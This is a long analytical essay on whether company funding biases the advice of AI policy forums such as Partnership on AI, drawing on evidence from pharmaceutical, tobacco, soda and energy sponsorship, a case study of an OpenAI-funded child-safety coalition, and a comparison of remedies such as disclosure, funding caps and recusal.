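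Fabbri and colleagues also included a report finding that 110 of the 147 patient groups (75%) that opposed a plan to cut US spending on expensive drugs had industry funding. In broad samples, 43% to 83% of patient groups had such funding, so a random selection of groups might have had a similar rate. The report didn't compare the opponents with groups that backed the plan or said nothing, so it doesn't show whether industry-funded groups were more likely to oppose the plan.

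The best single study concerns opioid painkillers. In late 2015 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drafted a guideline to limit their use for chronic pain, and 158 organisations commented. Dora Lin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University graded each comment from supportive to unsupportive. The people who looked up each organisation's funding did not know its position, according to Healio's *Comments on proposed CDC guidelines lack transparency for conflicts of interest* (2017). They found that 45 of the organisations had received money from opioid makers.

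Of those 45 groups, 62% supported the guideline at least in general terms, compared with 80% of all 158. The 80% includes the funded groups, so it understates the difference between them and the rest. About 17 funded groups (38%) opposed the guideline, which leaves roughly 14 opponents among the other 113 (12%). Among the patient groups, for which Fabbri and colleagues obtained separate figures, four of the nine with opioid money supported the guideline, compared with 15 of the 17 without industry money.

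Groups with opioid funding opposed the guideline at about three times the rate of other groups, yet most of them supported it even though it threatened their funders' sales. Anson's *Bias and Conflict of Interest in Opioid Guidelines Study*, on a news site for pain patients, took this majority as disproof of the theory that funding influences groups' positions, but it shows only that a grant does not guarantee a group's vote. If a payment raised the chance of opposition from 12% to 38%, the effect would be large, and most recipients would still vote against the payer's interests. The original study also counted any payment, however small, which may have diluted the effect of large ones.

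Anson also pointed out that co-author Andrew Kolodny ran a group that campaigns against heavy opioid prescribing and had helped to draft the guideline. Kolodny and the senior author, Caleb Alexander, had written to the CDC with "unqualified support" for it, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Some Doctors' Groups Blocked Opioid Reform*. Their counts are easy to check, so this is a reason to be careful with their interpretation more than with their numbers. Alexander told Anson that the study "was not designed for causal inference".

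Drug companies may fund groups that already share their interests, which could explain the whole pattern. The Cancer Action Network, the campaigning arm of the American Cancer Society, refused to endorse the draft guideline in any way. It counted three opioid makers among its "Corporate Heroes" in 2015. A former lobbyist for the network said it feared that cancer patients would lose access to their medicine, and a cancer charity would have had that fear without any donation. Drug companies also choose whom to fund by disease. In Australia, the biggest sponsors of patient groups tended to have drugs under consideration for the conditions those groups represent, the limbic reported. A company that sells painkillers would naturally fund groups for people in pain, and those groups would also worry most about a guideline that restricts painkillers.

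Patient groups report little pressure. ProPublica reported that in a US survey, fewer than 8% said they had felt pressed to conform to corporate donors' interests, and nearly 14% had turned down a gift because of a possible conflict. The president of the International Pain Foundation told Anson that no drug company had ever asked it to comment on the guideline. Groups would probably give such answers if companies mostly chose sympathetic ones, and people are also reluctant to admit that they gave in to a donor.

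### Reviews of research on passive smoking

The largest effect on record comes from research on tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Of these, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of the 39. After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed, Barnes and Bero found that a tie to the industry was the only factor that predicted this conclusion (odds ratio 88.4, confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

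An odds ratio is not comparable with the ratios from medicine, because it grows much faster when the two groups are far apart. If 90% of one group and 10% of another reached the same conclusion, the odds ratio would be 81 but the relative risk only 9. Even so, the gap is several times larger than any in the drug literature.

The industry probably did not change many of these authors' minds. It sought out scientists who doubted the harm and paid them to write, so the study would have found a large gap between authors with and without industry ties even if none had changed their conclusions for money. Authors without known ties wrote the other ten reviews that found no harm, which suggests that some scientists doubted it without being paid. Sincere sceptics were useful to the industry because its main aim, according to the European Environment Agency, was to create controversy about the risks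 of its products.

Tobacco companies also paid for conferences. *Sponsored Symposia on Environmental Tobacco-Smoke* found that 46% of the articles from these symposia agreed with the industry's position, compared with 20% of articles in scientific journals. Only 22% of the symposium articles assessed the health effects of passive smoking, compared with 49% of the journal articles. Some of this difference comes from who attended, since 35% of the symposium articles had authors with industry ties, compared with 6% of the journal articles.

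This is about as close as the health literature comes to a company-sponsored AI event. But the tobacco companies had much more control over their programmes than AI conference sponsors do, since academics usually choose most of the papers at an AI conference.

### Soda, electricity and gas

The clearest examples of groups changing their public positions after a grant involve soda makers. In 2003 the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry, an association of children's dentists. The academy had warned that frequent sugar in any drink could contribute to tooth decay. After the grant, its president said the evidence on the exact role of soft drinks was unclear. Save the Children dropped its campaign for soda taxes in 2010, after receiving a $5 million grant from PepsiCo's foundation. It denied any connection. The timing suggests influence in both cases,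 but critics noticed them because the groups changed their positions, and nobody has counted the soda grants that were not followed by a change.

Aaron and Siegel (2017) found that Coca-Cola and PepsiCo sponsored 95 US national health organisations between 2011 and 2015 while lobbying against more than two dozen public health bills. They did not test whether the money changed any organisation's position. The study shows only that the opportunity for influence was widespread, though people often cite it as proof that influence occurred.

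US electric utilities have given money to state and local chapters of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The New York Times reported in 2020 that some chapters then sided with the utilities against rooftop solar power or energy efficiency rules. These chapters argued that subsidies for solar panels raise bills for poorer customers who can't afford panels. Some economists without utility funding make the same argument, so a chapter could hold this view sincerely. The national NAACP evidently thought the gifts mattered, because it warned its chapters against being used by energy companies. A parent body with its own income could give that warning, but an independent charity the size of a chapter might have had nobody to restrain it.

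The Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, is the best-known case of a group that turned against its funder. TIME reported in 2012 that the club took more than $25 million between 2007 and 2010 for its campaign against coal, mostly from people connected with the gas company Chesapeake Energy. Gas competes with coal, so the company and the club both wanted the campaign to succeed, for different reasons. When members grew worried about drilling for shale gas, a new executive director stopped the donations and refused further ones, and the club went on to campaign against gas too. It could do this because it had many other donors. The case also supports the agenda effect, since gas-industry money had helped keep the club's attention on coal for three years.

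The only large quantitative study of environmental research covers 26 university energy centres in the US, Canada and the UK, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas*. *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) used software to score the tone of more than a million sentences from the centres' reports. Centres with fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Papp told Gizmodo that centres less dependent on such money showed the opposite preference.

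The finding has met serious criticism from Jason Bordoff, who runs Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the centres the study classed as fossil-funded. In *Comments on Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) pointed out that the software scored how positive a whole sentence was rather than its attitude to gas, so it would rate "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" as very positive. About a third of the extracts from the centre's reports were tables, page headers and scrambled columns rather than sentences, and the second most positive passage was a list of references. When Bordoff and Heal ran the centre's 1,556 sentences on natural gas through ChatGPT, it rated 24% of them as positive, compared with 68% for the original software.

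This shows that the software measured opinion poorly, but not that the study's conclusion was wrong. Bordoff and Heal rescored only their own centre. If the software exaggerated the tone of every centre's sentences equally, the gap between centres would remain. Settling the question would require scoring all 26 centres with the better tool.

Bordoff and Heal's other objections are harder to answer. Many of the comparison centres study mainly climate change, while Bordoff's also covers markets and geopolitics, so its reports on gas discuss pipelines and war as well as emissions. The study found that the less fossil-funded centres were more favourable to oil than the fossil-funded ones, although the sponsors earn far more from oil than from gas. It also found that centres without fossil money were more favourable to gas than to wind. Bordoff and Heal have an obvious interest in the outcome,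 but these results come from the study itself. The study is still decent evidence that fossil-funded centres write differently, but it is weak evidence that the money is the reason.

*Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) says that donations to Bordoff's centre are general-use gifts, so the centre has the same safeguard as PAI. But an oil company can still choose to support a centre that studies oil markets rather than one that studies emissions.

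Companies have sometimes planned to exploit such choices. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, 2024) cites a 1978 manual that advised industries facing regulation to give grants to leading experts, and added that "the experts themselves must not recognize that they have lost their objectivity". Defenders of sponsorship often object that critics imagine a strategy where there is only philanthropy. The manual does answer that objection, though it does not show whether the strategy worked.

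The bodies most like AI forums in structure are international multistakeholder initiatives, which set standards for industries such as clothing and palm oil. The nonprofit MSI Integrity reviewed 40 of them in 2020 and concluded that they were not effective at holding companies to account or protecting the people affected, and that governments should regulate instead. This matches Access Now's experience in PAI. But the review covered outcomes and governance without a comparison group of initiatives that had no company money, so it can't show whether funding or company seats caused the weakness, or whether voluntary standards are weak whoever pays for them.

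### How far the findings carry over to AI

Trials limit how inaccurate sponsored advice about a drug can be, but most forum recommendations have no such check. Sponsored advice seems to favour sponsors more where authors have more freedom. Nejstgaard and colleagues found the highest ratio, 2.62, for opinion pieces and suggested that these leave more room for interpretation than guidelines do, although the interval is so wide that the difference may be due to chance. The lack of a measurable right answer therefore makes a similar effect in AI more likely, but also harder to prove, because nobody can show that the advice is wrong.

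Medical questions don't always have settled answers either. The CDC published its opioid guideline in 2016, and in 2022 it proposed a new version without the specific limits on dose and duration. The American Medical Association strongly supported removing them. Some groups that appeared to speak for opioid makers in 2016 had objected to limits that the agency later dropped. Some questions that AI forums handle also have measurable answers, such as how often platforms label AI-generated images, and the medical findings should apply better to those questions.

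Tobacco companies sold essentially one product, and the scientists they funded were writing about whether it killed people. There was no middle position that both sides could accept. PAI's founding companies sell hundreds of products, and Microsoft or Amazon could stop selling facial recognition to the police without much damage to its business. Because a diversified sponsor has less reason to fight any one recommendation, sponsorship is less likely to affect most forum publications as much as it affected tobacco research. The exceptions are companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, whose business is largely their most advanced models. For them, a recommendation to limit the training of such models would be much closer to a warning about cigarettes.

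A company's stake also depends on what the advice can do. When an advisory committee votes against a drug, the manufacturer may lose the whole market. A forum's white paper binds nobody, so it can only make a loss more likely. If a new rule would cost a company $1 billion, and a forum's paper made the rule one percentage point more likely, the paper would cost the company $10 million on average. That is more than all the companies together gave PAI in 2024, so the company would have good reason to care what the draft says. But few forum papers put anything like that much at risk, and guidance on how to disclose that a video is synthetic puts very little at risk. These stakes make sponsorship less likely to affect most forum advice and more likely to affect advice that lawmakers are about to use.

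Some defenders of AI forums expect competition among sponsors to protect the advice, because Google would object if a forum wrote its guidance to suit Microsoft's products, and vice versa. Having several rival sponsors does make it harder for a forum to favour one company's product, which is the kind of bias that much of the evidence on drugs concerns.

Rival sponsors still have some interests in common, though. Five leading opioid makers gave nearly $9 million to 14 advocacy groups over five years, according to a report publicised by the US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Stricter prescribing would have reduced sales for all five. Having several AI companies as sponsors, rather than one, should therefore make little difference to advice on licensing, liability or bans.

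There are fewer precedents for sponsors that ask for regulation. Tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking was harmful, so researchers knew what a sponsored conclusion would look like. AI companies differ on regulation, and Anthropic has spent heavily on campaigns in favour of AI rules. Outright denial of risk is therefore less likely in a company-funded AI forum than it was in a tobacco symposium.

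But a company that wants regulation still prefers some kinds to others. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the US drug regulator power over tobacco, while its main rivals opposed it, partly because they expected the rules to protect the market leader. AI sponsors might tilt a forum's advice towards rules that protect their own position, and that advice could look strict. Barnes and Bero's method would not work in such cases, because it depended on knowing in advance which conclusion the sponsors wanted. For AI, researchers would first have to record what each company had asked for on each question, then check whether the forums it funds moved towards that position.

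## Whether disclosure and stricter funding rules work

Readers can't check whether a forum's advice favours its sponsors unless they know who the sponsors are. Disclosure, a public statement of who paid, how much and for what, is the mildest remedy because it forbids nothing and costs little. It works only if the information reaches the people who rely on the advice and they know how to use it. Stricter rules limit the money or keep funders from shaping the text, but they usually leave a forum with less income or expertise.

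### What readers can find out

US charities must publish their annual tax returns, but these can give detailed spending figures without naming donors. For 2024, Partnership on AI (PAI) reported $8,378,072 in contributions without naming any contributor. It did report the pay of its senior staff to the dollar, up to $337,293, and the $637,513 it spent on office rent, utilities and cleaning, along with the landlord's name.

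US charities report their large donors to the tax agency, the IRS, on a form called Schedule B, but a public charity may legally remove the names before publishing its return. Because the Partnership on AI passes the test of broad public support, it has to report to the IRS only donors who gave at least 2% of the year's contributions. In 2024 that threshold was about $168,000.

Private foundations must list the recipient and amount of each grant in their tax returns, so anyone can look up their grants to PAI. Granted AI, a site that compiles these returns, lists 2024 grants to PAI of $250,000 each from the Annie E. Casey and MacArthur foundations, and $125,000 from Ford. The MacArthur Foundation's website also gives the dates and purpose of its grants, such as $800,000 over two and a half years from 2020 for general operating support. A company that gives directly, rather than through its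 own foundation, doesn't have to list its grants. A reader can therefore account for about half of the foundation money that PAI reported for 2024 and none of the corporate money.

The foundation returns also hint at who gave PAI the $15.0 million that exceeded the IRS threshold for large gifts between 2020 and 2024. Granted AI counts $4 million in foundation grants to PAI from four funders. Even if all of that were above the threshold, at least $11 million came from other donors, and companies are the obvious candidates. The count is incomplete, since PAI has named six foundations as funders and foreign foundations may not file US returns. But to account for the rest, the missing foundations would have had to give nearly three times as much as the four that Granted AI found.

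Forums differ in what they disclose. The International Centre of Expertise in Montreal on Artificial Intelligence (CEIMIA) supports the Global Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder body that works with governments. Its report on making AI rules and standards compatible across countries, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), discloses that Google.org paid for the report, three webinars, three op-eds and a workshop, but not how much it paid. The report names the ten members of the advisory group that reviewed it, two of whom work for Microsoft, and states that its authors had no conflicts of interest.

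That declaration is open to question. One author, Phillip Dawson, was head of AI policy at Armilla AI, a company that assesses and insures AI systems, and the report's plan for standards bodies includes making certification and assurance "the unifying layer". His employer's business could gain from that recommendation, but Faveri and colleagues evidently didn't count this as a conflict. Dawson may have believed in assurance long before he took the job. Readers can see who employs him, but those who saw only the declaration would have missed the possible conflict.

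AI4ALL, the training charity whose council writes white papers, groups its funders by how much they give. It lists Google.org and Salesforce at $250,000 or more, General Motors and Indeed at $100,000 to $249,000, and Atlassian at $50,000 to $99,000. Readers mainly need to know whether a company gives enough for the charity to miss the money, and they can judge that from these bands.

| | PAI | CEIMIA's report | AI4ALL |
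|---|---|---|---|
| Names of company funders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sums | Only the companies' total share | No | In bands |
| Purpose of the money | General support, with exceptions | Yes, item by item | No purpose given for each gift |
| Staff and board ties | Directors named | Authors' and advisers' employers named | None on the funder list |

PAI has also published a disclosure for a single study. Partnership on AI's *Funding Disclosure* states that PAI paid for the study itself, that Apple makes charitable contributions to PAI, and that an Apple employee sat on PAI's board when the study first came out. Readers could learn this without searching for a tax return. PAI left out how much Apple gives and whether anyone at Apple commented on a draft. Comments would matter more than the board seat, because PAI's directors don't decide the outcome of individual projects. Still, a note like this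 takes one paragraph, and PAI could attach one to every paper on a subject in which a funder has a product.

Lawmakers could go further and make every charity publish its donors, but US courts have protected donors' privacy for good reasons. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced violence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the court struck down California's demand that charities give the state their Schedule B forms, which name major donors, even though the state had promised to keep the forms confidential.

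Critics of AI companies have a similar worry about disclosure. When OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that opposed its restructuring, its lawyer Ann O'Leary accused them of trying to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders, The Decoder reported. Some donors to a small charity would stop giving if it meant attracting a large company's lawyers. A rule covering only gifts from companies with a stake in the advice would avoid most of this problem, since a company like Microsoft has little need for protection from PAI's readers.

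### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

O'Leary also appears in a California case in which people did not know that OpenAI was the funder. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had co-sponsored the bill, and KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reported that OpenAI lobbyists had opposed it. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

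Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the new measure, and its founder, Jim Steyer, welcomed OpenAI's "full support". The measure would have made companies work out which users were children, stopped chatbots from simulating romance with them, banned advertising aimed at children and required independent safety audits. Critics of PAI had to infer that companies want charities for their credibility, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said so openly. He told KQED that the partnership appealed to the company because voters, lawmakers and parents trust Common Sense Media, and that trust mattered for "the societal license to be able to operate".

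OpenAI put its sponsorship on the official record. On 22 January, O'Leary signed OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form on which a limited liability company tells California who its members are. It names the campaign committee as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a reference to child safety. The form doesn't show how much OpenAI was spending on the campaign. The only sum on it, $61 billion, appears to be a parent company's stake in OpenAI's operating company.

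Other advocates objected to the measure itself. In February two groups that had sponsored AI laws, CITED and Tech Oversight California, warned lawmakers in a letter that it defined harm to children too narrowly and would shield companies from liability. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that John Bennett of CITED also complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out groups it used to work with. Once voters had approved the measure, changing it would have taken two-thirds of the legislature. After meeting their critics, Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) and others asked OpenAI to withdraw it completely, writing that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules".

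That month the coalition asked child safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities. On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that the coalition's emails and website had not mentioned OpenAI, and that several groups had signed up without knowing who was behind it. The newspaper called the priorities "vague but fairly uncontroversial". It described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, which had pledged $10 million to promote the act. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also heads a company that sells age verification. The committee's registered name would not have revealed that interest.

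Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* that lawyers working for OpenAI founded the coalition, and that at least two groups withdrew when they learned of the company's role. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join for the same reason. One nonprofit leader did not accuse the organisers of lying but called their emails "pretty misleading". According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition. That wording suggested the group had existed without OpenAI.

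In its emails, the coalition looked like a front group, although anyone who checked its registration could have found the sponsor. The case is weak evidence that standing forums hide their sponsors, because the coalition was a campaign with one funder and a fixed goal, while PAI has many funders and names them on its website. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed any group's opinion. The groups that left had presumably agreed with the priorities, which did not change after they learned who was paying. They objected to lending OpenAI their names, so for them the sponsor's identity was part of what they were endorsing. They learned who the sponsor was from a newspaper or from each other, weeks after OpenAI had told the state.

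The legislature eventually produced its own bill, S.B. 1119. Its authors included Senator Steve Padilla, who had argued that the legislature should handle the issue, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill that Newsom vetoed. On 28 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in strong support, citing its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". Common Sense Media had said it wrote that act. They could both be right if one wrote the act and the other paid for the campaign.

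S.B. 1119 kept several of the act's main ideas, including age checks, independent audits and limits on targeted advertising. OpenAI got much of what it had campaigned for through an ordinary public process, so leaving its name out of the emails probably gained it little. O'Leary's list of the provisions OpenAI supported didn't include a right for families to sue, which was one of EPIC's main concerns about the ballot measure.

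### What people do with a disclosure

Disclosure could make advice worse even when it reaches everyone. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value, with help from advisers who could examine it up close. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate and others when the estimator guessed high, and only some estimators learned that their adviser wanted a high guess.

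| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00. The estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between the advice and their guesses grew from $3.35 to $6.02. Because that $2.67 increase was smaller than the rise in the advice, their guesses still went up. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and felt entitled to do so once they had given a warning.

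The participants in the coin-jar experiment were strangers with no reputation to lose. An AI forum publishes under its own name and rival experts can criticise it, so its staff have less freedom to exaggerate. But the researchers could count the coins to check the guesses, while most forum recommendations have no true value to check them against.

Disclosure can also discourage advisers from taking on a conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them. Advisers who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, so that they would have nothing to disclose. This experiment is closer to a forum's situation than the coin experiment is, because a forum can refuse a gift. If PAI had to print the size of each company's gift on the front of every paper, it might refuse some gifts.

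Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues surveyed economists and members of the American public for *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025). They found that a conflict of interest lowered trust in an economics paper by more than a quarter on average, and that the size of the drop depended on the kind of conflict.

Treatment guidelines give a rough idea of whether a discount of a quarter is reasonable. Guidelines with company ties were favourable 53% of the time, compared with 42% for those without. If the ties caused the whole gap, they produced about a fifth of the favourable recommendations in guidelines with ties, which is close to a quarter. The same discount would have been far too small for reviews of passive smoking, where authors with tobacco ties wrote most of the papers that found no harm.

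People also tend to distrust sponsored work equally whether it is good or bad. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that doctors were willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when its maker had funded the trial as when the government had, whether the trial was rigorous or weak. A reader who treated PAI this way would distrust its critical report on pretrial software as much as its guidance on products its sponsors sell. PAI would then get little credit for publishing something its funders disliked.

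Disclosure can help readers discount only the advice that a forum writes. PAI's readers could know exactly what Amazon and Microsoft gave in 2020 and still have no recommendation on facial recognition to discount. Disclosure is therefore most useful against the influence effect and least useful against the agenda effect, which has somewhat better support in PAI's record.

### Refusing, capping and pooling company money

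Some AI organisations avoid company money. The AI Now Institute, which took some in its early years, now relies mainly on foundations. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 and has been its main funder. Both institutes are partners in PAI, so a charity can turn down companies' money and still work with them. PAI charges charities no dues, so the companies that AI Now criticises help fund its participation.

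Refusing company money would be much harder for a forum. Without the $7.2 million or so that companies gave it in 2024, PAI would have had about $1.8 million for $8.4 million in spending, and its savings would have covered the gap for about 13 months. In May 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders. Replacing the company money would take more than 14 grants of that size every year. PAI would also be competing for philanthropic support with groups that test AI models, which already find it unpredictable and too small. Refusal would have cost PAI less in 2025, when companies supplied 53% of its revenue according to Partnership on AI, but it would still have lost about half its income.

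A cap on company money is gentler. The IRS's public support test already works a little like one, because it counts only part of very large gifts from any single donor. This limits dependence on a few donors, but the test applies in the same way whatever the donors' interests are. If 17 AI companies supplied a charity's entire income in equal shares, the test would count 2% of that income from each as public support. The total would be 34%, just over the required third, so the charity would pass.

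Capping companies' combined share of revenue would address this, but it would reduce income more than it seems to. If PAI had limited companies to half its revenue in 2024 and raised nothing extra elsewhere, it could have accepted only $1.8 million from them, to match the $1.8 million it got from other sources. Its income would have fallen by 60%.

A cap would also tempt forums to reclassify donors. PAI got 53% of its 2025 revenue from companies, so it could have met a 50% cap by reclassifying 3% of its income from corporate to philanthropic. Grants from the OpenAI Foundation would make this easy. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI and its foundation are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". A workable cap would have to count any funder whose assets depend mainly on an AI company as part of that company.

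Pooling puts several funders' money into one fund, which then chooses the recipients, as at Humanity AI. A charity that offends one member has some protection if the others still support it, but it can no longer ask each funder separately. If it applied to five independent foundations, it could be refused by four and still get a grant, whereas a pooled fund makes one decision. Pools also make company money harder to trace, as at Current AI, though this matters little when all the members are foundations.

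### Keeping the funder away from the text

A forum can also take a company's money and stop the company from affecting what the forum publishes. In November 2026, OpenAI signed a charter on AI and children at the Paris Peace Forum and pledged $2 million to a research network on the subject, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reported that the research teams will control their own conclusions and publish negative and inconclusive findings. The promise to publish is particularly useful because a funder can bias a field by leaving disappointing results unpublished.

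These terms protect researchers' findings better than their choice of what to study. OpenAI's money will go to tools for measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children, so a team that wanted to study whether young children should use chatbots at all might need another funder. The terms also can't stop researchers from worrying about the next grant, though a single $2 million pledge shared among several teams is unlikely to make anyone very cautious. The main drawback is for OpenAI, which may pay for findings that its opponents use in court.

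Recusal means that people with a stake in a decision stay out of it, and PAI has a version of this for its own business. Directors, officers and key employees must tell the board about any financial interest in a transaction the board is considering, according to Partnership on AI. The wording closely follows an IRS sample policy, under which the person then leaves the room while the others vote. PAI's rule would cover a contract with a director's firm, but probably not a recommendation that affected the sales of a director's employer, since a recommendation is not a transaction.

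Applying recusal to advice would be far more disruptive. In the EU's expert group, a rule against deciding on your employer's products could have removed up to 23 of the 52 members from the vote on red lines. The red lines would probably have survived, but industry members had already threatened to leave over one word, so they were unlikely to stay while others wrote the text. A milder rule would let company members submit evidence and comments in public while the remaining members chose the wording. The forum would keep most of the companies' knowledge, and readers could see what the companies had asked for.

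METR's conflict policy tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on an assessment, and how those people contributed. Staff then ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. This avoids long lists of forbidden ties and makes staff consider how much each one matters. The policy covers the staff who do the work, and Bak-Coleman argues that it should also cover the organisation's donors.

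The weakness of METR's test is that insiders have to imagine what an outsider would think. METR presumably thinks it passes, while Bak-Coleman, an actual outsider, doubts it. Before publishing a paper, a forum could settle such disagreements by showing the full funding details to several groups whose endorsement it wants and asking whether they would still sign. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition went through something like this by accident, and at least two groups said no.

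Applied literally, the test would fail nearly every company-funded forum, whatever its staff do, if readers trust conflicted work about a quarter less on average and a quarter counts as material. The test is more useful for comparing rules. A forum could ask outsiders whether they would trust a paper on facial recognition more if Microsoft had no part in drafting it or if Microsoft had given no money that year, and then adopt the rule that raised trust more.
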